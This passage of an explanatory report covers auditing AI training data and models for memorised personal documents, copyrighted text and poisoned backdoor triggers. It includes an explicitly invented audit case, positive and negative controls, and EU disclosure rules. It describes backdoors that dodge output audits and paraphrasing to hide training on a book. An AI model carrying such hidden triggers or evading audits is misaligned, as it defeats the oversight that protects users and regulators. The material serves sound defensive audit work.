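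The results for LLaMA make this less convincing. The labels for the Wikipedia and Hacker News passages show whether a passage was in the part of the Pile used for training. Meta assembled LLaMA's training data separately, so these labels should have little to do with what LLaMA was trained on. Yet the AUROC for LLaMA was 0.90 on Wikipedia and 0.85 on Hacker News, higher than for any of the other six models. The classifier may partly have learned a difference between the two sets of texts. Auditors should also run this method on a model trained on neither set, where the AUROC should be about 0.5.

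Detection works better after fine-tuning, when the model has recently seen a small set of examples, often several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents one such attack. But these methods can fail when the text being tested is worded differently from the training text. Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts, then tested nine methods on the originals. The methods did much worse than when the model had trained on the originals, although it had still learned the content. Makhija and colleagues found the same weakness in their internal method, which recognised only 13–27% of training texts after slight rewording.

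A developer could therefore hide the use of a book by paraphrasing it before training. This would work less well for a phone number, which is useless if its digits change.

Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference alone is not sufficient evidence in a copyright dispute. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions, without technical analysis of the model.

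A very accurate membership test would create its own privacy risk. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026) proves that an attacker can reconstruct training data by running a sufficiently accurate test on a list of candidates. Someone who knows all but the last four digits of a phone number has 10,000 candidates. A test with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 wrong numbers, but one with a rate of 0.001% would usually flag only the right one.

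### Searching the data for the item

If the auditor has the training data, searching it for the item is simpler and much more reliable than membership inference. A search for one known phone number returns few false matches, because it looks for an exact string. Searching for every phone number is harder, because the search has to match a pattern instead. Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile with their own patterns for ordinary US phone numbers and found 1.28 million matches, of which they estimate only about 278,000 were real.

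Searching images for text takes more work, even when the number is known. Lohanimit and colleagues enlarged and rotated their ultrasound images, ran text recognition and corrected its output before looking for names and phone numbers. The search is easier for the résumé's owner, who can look for the scan itself by hash or embedding.

The auditor needs a separate test to find out whether the model stored the item, because a search can't show this. The search supplies the preceding text for a completion test, the caption for an image generator, and the number of copies, which is a good guide to the chance of extraction. The auditor can then repeat the test with invented details of the same kind. If the model completes the woman's real number but never an invented one placed in the same text, guessing is an unlikely explanation.

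Looking inside the model is most useful when these output tests find nothing. For example, adjusting the embedding recovered images that the original captions no longer produced. This method requires the weights and a copy of each image, but not the rest of the training data.

When the training data are secret, an outsider may only be able to use membership inference, which works least well on pretraining data. The developer can still search the data for the outsider, and a documented match would be much stronger evidence than a membership score.

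## Planning an audit and testing it before it is trusted

An auditor who finds no trace of poisoned data in a model has learned very little unless the same method works on a model known to be poisoned. A good audit therefore includes tests of its methods. It also starts with the methods that take the least effort and leaves the more demanding ones for questions that remain open.

### The order of work

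1. State what content the audit is looking for, how much of it would matter, and what access the auditor has. A single abuse image in the data matters, whereas a gender skew may matter only if it is large. The auditor should also write down beforehand what result would count as a finding, because almost any search through thousands of features will produce something that looks suspicious.
2. Run the cheapest data check that could find that amount. This may be a hash match, a keyword search or a classifier followed by human review.
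3. Test the model's outputs for the content that the data check found or could have missed.
4. Use internal methods for whatever is still unanswered.
5. Trace each internal finding to training examples, and read them.
6. If the budget allows, remove those examples, retrain the model and repeat the tests that found the problem.

An auditor without the training data has to start at the third step and can't do the last two. The table gives a reasonable plan for different kinds of content.

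| Content | With the training data | With the weights but not the data | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known illegal images | Hash matching by an authorised body | Lawful substitute tests, which show little | The same substitute tests |
| One person's document | Search by hash, embedding or text, then try to reproduce it | Adjust the prompt embedding towards her copy, and compare with unseen documents | Prompt with the likely caption |
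| Private details of unknown people | Classifier or text recognition, then human review | Generate many pictures and look for near-identical ones | The same |
| Common skews | Count, then compare with the outputs | SAE, then intervention | Count in the outputs |
| Poison with an unknown trigger | Search for odd repetitions, then compare checkpoints | Compare checkpoints, if an earlier one is available | Unlikely to succeed |
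| Harmful advice in fine-tuning data | Have a language model read it, then score it with a concept direction | Compare with a clean fine-tuned model | Prompts from the relevant field |

Tracing takes less computation if the developer plans for it. With dattri-LLM, Liu and colleagues' attribution software, a developer can save each example's gradients during an ordinary training run and reuse them later for several methods. If the finding is a feature or a probe direction rather than a particular output, the auditor can trace it with Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence method.

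### Positive controls

A positive control is a test on a model that is known to contain the target. The auditor plants similar content in copies of the model at several rates and runs the whole audit on each copy. The detection limit is the lowest rate at which the audit reliably finds the planted content. It should be measured this way rather than calculated from a formula, as CANARY's estimated limit of 0.3% was.

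One planted model per rate is not enough. If the audit finds the content in all *m* planted models, the lowest true detection rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$r_{\min} = 0.05^{1/m}$$

This is 37% for three models, 74% for ten and 90% for 29.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of this kind, including the method's failures. The method looks for poison that affects one task in an instruction-tuned language model. It shortlists tasks that might be affected and then tests each one. It named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged about 3% of clean ones. In 44 of the 52 failures, the method missed the poison even when the researchers gave it the right task to test. A clean result would therefore be weak evidence that a model is free of poison, since the method misses about half of the poisoned models.

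Planted content should be as similar as possible to the content the audit is meant to find. An auditor should also vary the wording, the training method and the trigger, because the results of Szablewski and colleagues depended strongly on how they planted each quirk.

The auditor should run a simple baseline on the same models with planted behaviours, such as a keyword search of the data or a measure of how much the outputs have changed, and compare it with the feature audit at a similar false-alarm rate, because the baseline sometimes does better. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits of a model's outputs almost always missed the planted behaviour, but monitoring the training data caught it.

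### Negative controls

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the randomized model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe did better than chance.

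A negative control is a test on something that cannot contain the finding. Three are especially useful in an audit:

- A benign fine-tune is a copy of the base model trained on similar data known to be clean. If the audit flags it too, the method may be responding to any fine-tuning.
- Shuffled labels show how strong a result the search can produce by luck.
- An untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the structure of the inputs, as in the experiments by Heap and colleagues.

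*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) contains a good example of a shuffled-label test. The researchers compared the average strength of every SAE feature on two sets of prompts, and the largest difference was 31.55. Then they shuffled the prompts between the sets 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time, whichever feature it belonged to. These averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55. If *k* of *B* shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

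$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1 + B}$$

Here it is 1/201, or just under 0.5%. Taking the maximum over all features matters because the researchers also searched all features for the real result. Comparing one chosen feature with its own shuffled values would not account for that search.

These tests often take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that shuffling labels or scrambling a layer needs no retraining, and that 20 shuffles are enough to get *p* below 0.05. A benign fine-tune takes more compute because somebody has to train it.

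Passing the negative controls does not show that a feature's label is correct. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled SAE features in small language models with the next word most over-represented where each feature was active. This test correctly rejected all 16 fake features. The paper then removed real features that had passed. For 45% of the 405 features, this made the model worse specifically at predicting the labelled word, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

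The other 55% may have had the wrong label, or the removal test may have missed their effect. To find out, the researchers ran a positive control on the test, using directions that ought to affect the labelled word. The test was reliable in only two of the four setups. In those two, it detected 90% of the directions but supported only 40% of the features, so poor sensitivity explains little of the gap there. However, adding features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them across all four setups. An auditor should therefore not clear a suspicious feature just because one intervention had no effect.

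### False alarms among thousands of features

Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features unrelated to the content an auditor is looking for, and each has a 1% chance of passing the auditor's test. About 160 of them will pass. If the dictionary also has 20 relevant features and 16 of those pass, only one in eleven of the features that pass will be relevant.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, each feature would have to pass a threshold of 0.05/16,000, or about three in a million. This is strict enough to miss many real but weak features. Checking each feature separately with shuffled labels would also take about 320,000 shuffles, whereas a test based on the maximum over all features needs only 20.

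An auditor who can tolerate a few false alarms can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are false alarms. Barber and Candès introduced one way to do this in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014). A knockoff is a fake copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. The researcher makes it without looking at the labels, so it can't contain any extra information about them.

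*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied a later version of the method to an SAE. The task was to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 4,096 sentences and the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

1. Keep the 512 features with the highest average strength, out of 32,768.
2. Make a knockoff of each.
3. Train one classifier on all 1,024, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
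4. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the original's:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

5. Select the features with *W* of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of features that score at least *t* below their knockoffs therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones score at least *t* above theirs. If 50 features score at least *t* above their knockoffs and four score at least *t* below, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 4)/50, or 10%.

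With *q* set to 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 features, of which about 13 would be false selections on average. The method can miss a relevant feature because its effect is weak or because a similar feature got the weight instead, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the original features. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a bell-curve model, which is a rough match for features that are never negative and mostly zero.

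The bigger problem for an auditor is that the method began by discarding the least active 98% of the dictionary's features, which would probably have included any feature for identity documents. The experiment also did not test whether the selected features affect the model's behaviour.

Splitting the data is a simpler option. The auditor screens all 16,000 features on half of the inputs, keeps the best 20, and tests only those on the other half. If all 20 were irrelevant, they would produce 0.2 false alarms on average at a 1% threshold. This works only if the content is common enough to appear in both halves.

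### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A company has bought an image generator that a contractor fine-tuned on one million scraped pictures. The company has the pictures and captions, the fine-tuned model and the base checkpoint. Some pictures came from a flat-rental website where people upload identity documents, and the company guesses that the training data includes about 300 of these documents. It has also received an anonymous warning that somebody planted a trigger, wording that makes the generator draw hidden content.

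| Step | Examined | Hits expected | Found | False alarms | Detection limit | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 3,000 pictures | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 documents | 4 |
| Document classifier | 1 million pictures | 270 | 240 | 2,000 pictures | 2 documents | 6 |
| Captions as prompts | 170 documents | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | Reproduced in 3% of attempts | 2 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 169 documents | 1 | 1 | 0 | About 10 copies | 2 |
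| Search for odd phrases | 1 million captions | 1, if planted | 0 | 200 phrases | 100 poisoned pictures | 3 |
| Checkpoint comparison | 16,000 features | 1 or more, if planted | 0 | About 160 features | 1,000 poisoned pictures | 62, with controls |

A reviewer looks at a random sample of 3,000 pictures for five seconds each and finds no documents. When a sample of *n* pictures contains none, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/*n*, which here is one in 1,000. The data could therefore still contain up to about 1,000 documents. The sample rules out a much larger problem, but it can't show whether the 300 documents that the company expects are there.

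To measure the document classifier's recall, the auditor mixes 200 specimen documents into the data. The classifier finds 180 of them, or 90%. It also flags 2,240 other pictures, which reviewers check at ten seconds each, and 240 of these show real documents. Correcting for recall gives an estimate of 240/0.9, or about 267 such pictures in the data. If the real scans are blurrier than the specimens, the classifier misses a larger share of them and the true number is higher. The 240 pictures show 170 different documents, one of which appears 60 times, another 12 times and the rest once each.

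The auditor generates 100 pictures from each document's caption, and reviewers compare the closest picture with the original. They do the same for 170 specimens that the model never saw. One document has 60 copies in the fine-tuning data, and the generator reproduces it in 31 of 100 pictures. The base checkpoint never reproduces it, so the generator evidently learned it during fine-tuning. The generator reproduces none of the other documents in 100 attempts each, but the true rate for each could still be as high as 3%.

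**Adjusted embeddings.** The auditor then tries to recover the other 169 documents by adjusting the prompt embedding, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did. Within 50 steps, this recovers the document with 12 copies, but none of the 168 single-copy documents and none of the unseen specimens. To interpret this result, the auditor fine-tunes another copy of the base model with 80 planted specimens, 20 at each of four copy counts. The method recovers none of the specimens with one copy, three with five, 17 with ten and all 20 with 50. The auditor therefore can't use it to tell whether the model memorised the single-copy documents.

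To find the trigger, the auditor lists phrases that are much more common in these captions than in ordinary web captions. Reviewers check the top 200, spending a minute on each, and find only product names and the like. In a test with ten planted phrases, each in 100 captions, the search found all ten. But it would miss a trigger made of two ordinary words that rarely appear together, such as "harbour" and "violin".

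To compare the two checkpoints, the auditor runs all the captions through both, so any trigger in the data will be among the inputs. An SAE trained on the differences gives 16,000 features, and the auditor scores each by its estimated effect on the picture. For controls, the auditor fine-tunes 40 more copies of the base model on licensed pictures. Ten are clean, and each of the other 30 has a two-word trigger planted at one of three rates.

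The auditor sets the threshold at the score that 1% of features exceed in the clean models, about 160 features per model. In the audited model, 171 features exceed it, hardly more than expected by chance. The auditor strengthens each of these 171 features while the model generates unrelated pictures. Three of them each make the same thing appear every time: a letting agent's logo, a style of packaging and scenes from a computer game. The captions that most strongly activate these three features contain explicit references to those things, so reviewers judge the features harmless.

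The reviewers also examine the 40 control models without knowing which are poisoned. As a baseline, they look at the captions whose pictures differ most between the two checkpoints.

| Poisoned pictures per million | Triggers found with features | Triggers found with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 100 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| None | 1 of 10, falsely | 1 of 10, falsely |

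The features seem to help when 300 pictures are poisoned, but ten models are too few to be sure, or to measure the false alarm rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The licensed pictures are probably tidier than scraped ones, so false alarms may be more common in practice. Carlini and Terzis showed that 300 poisoned pictures are a realistic threat.

The auditor deletes the 240 pictures and any near-copies, fine-tunes the base model again and repeats the tests. Neither of the two memorised documents appears. The company can use the retrained model with some confidence that it no longer reproduces those documents, but it can't be as confident that the model has no small trigger. The whole audit takes about 79 reviewer hours, including 60 on the 40 control models. The 42 extra fine-tuning runs take 25 GPU hours each, or 1,050 in total.

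### Reporting a null result

"The model contains no backdoor" would be a false summary of that audit. A usable report gives the method, the lowest rate it can detect and the evidence for that limit:

> We compared the checkpoints and found no trigger made of ordinary words at rates of 1,000 or more poisoned pictures per million. The method found 10 of 10 planted triggers at 1,000 per million, 6 of 10 at 300, and none at 100. It also wrongly reported a trigger in 1 of 10 clean models. It cannot find triggers that were already in the base model.

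For a data check, the limit has to allow for recall. If a detector with recall *r* finds nothing in *n* examples, the highest rate compatible with that result is about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{r\,n}$$

A classifier with a recall of 50% that finds nothing in a million pictures could still have missed up to six, provided that its misses are independent. If it always misses handwritten documents, for example, it could have missed any number of them.

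The audit report should also state whether each finding is descriptive, predictive or causal, what assumptions it rests on, and which other explanations remain open, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. For example, "A feature is active on passports" is only a descriptive claim.

### What regulators and developers do now

European privacy regulators already consider evidence from models as well as from data. Under EU law, a model that contains no personal data falls outside the data protection rules. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), a developer can call a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators judge this case by case from the developer's documentation, and must consider all the means that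 anyone is reasonably likely to use.

Webinar slides from the board's secretariat (EDPB, 2025) list what can support such a claim, including internal or external audits and tests of resistance to membership inference, regurgitation and reconstruction. Because "insignificant" sets no numerical threshold, a test with a stated detection limit would be much more useful to a regulator than a statement that no data leaked. If a developer releases the weights, the tests should include attacks that use them, such as adjusting the embedding.

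The summaries of training content required by the EU's AI Act don't have to include as much. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers a model trained on more than a billion images, but it describes the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It gives no error rates or detection limits, so a reader can't judge how well the filtering worked.

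The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* says the Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether the developer used a particular work. The office can still act on complaints, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*.

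More developers now publish these summaries. Earlier in 2026, only four providers had done so, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*. Enforcement began in August, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the lab found none. It grades summaries from A+ to F. The summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Midjourney's image and video models all got D+ for usefulness, and the one from Pleias, a small French developer, got A+.

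Developers also publish safety reports on new models, called system cards, and some now include internal analyses. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes using SAE features and activation oracles to investigate the model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also monitored activations on many transcripts from reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model learns from graded attempts at tasks. This comes close to an internal audit tied to training data, since the model learned from those attempts. But the model produced the attempts itself, so the owner of a scanned résumé can't learn from this monitoring what the model absorbed from the web.
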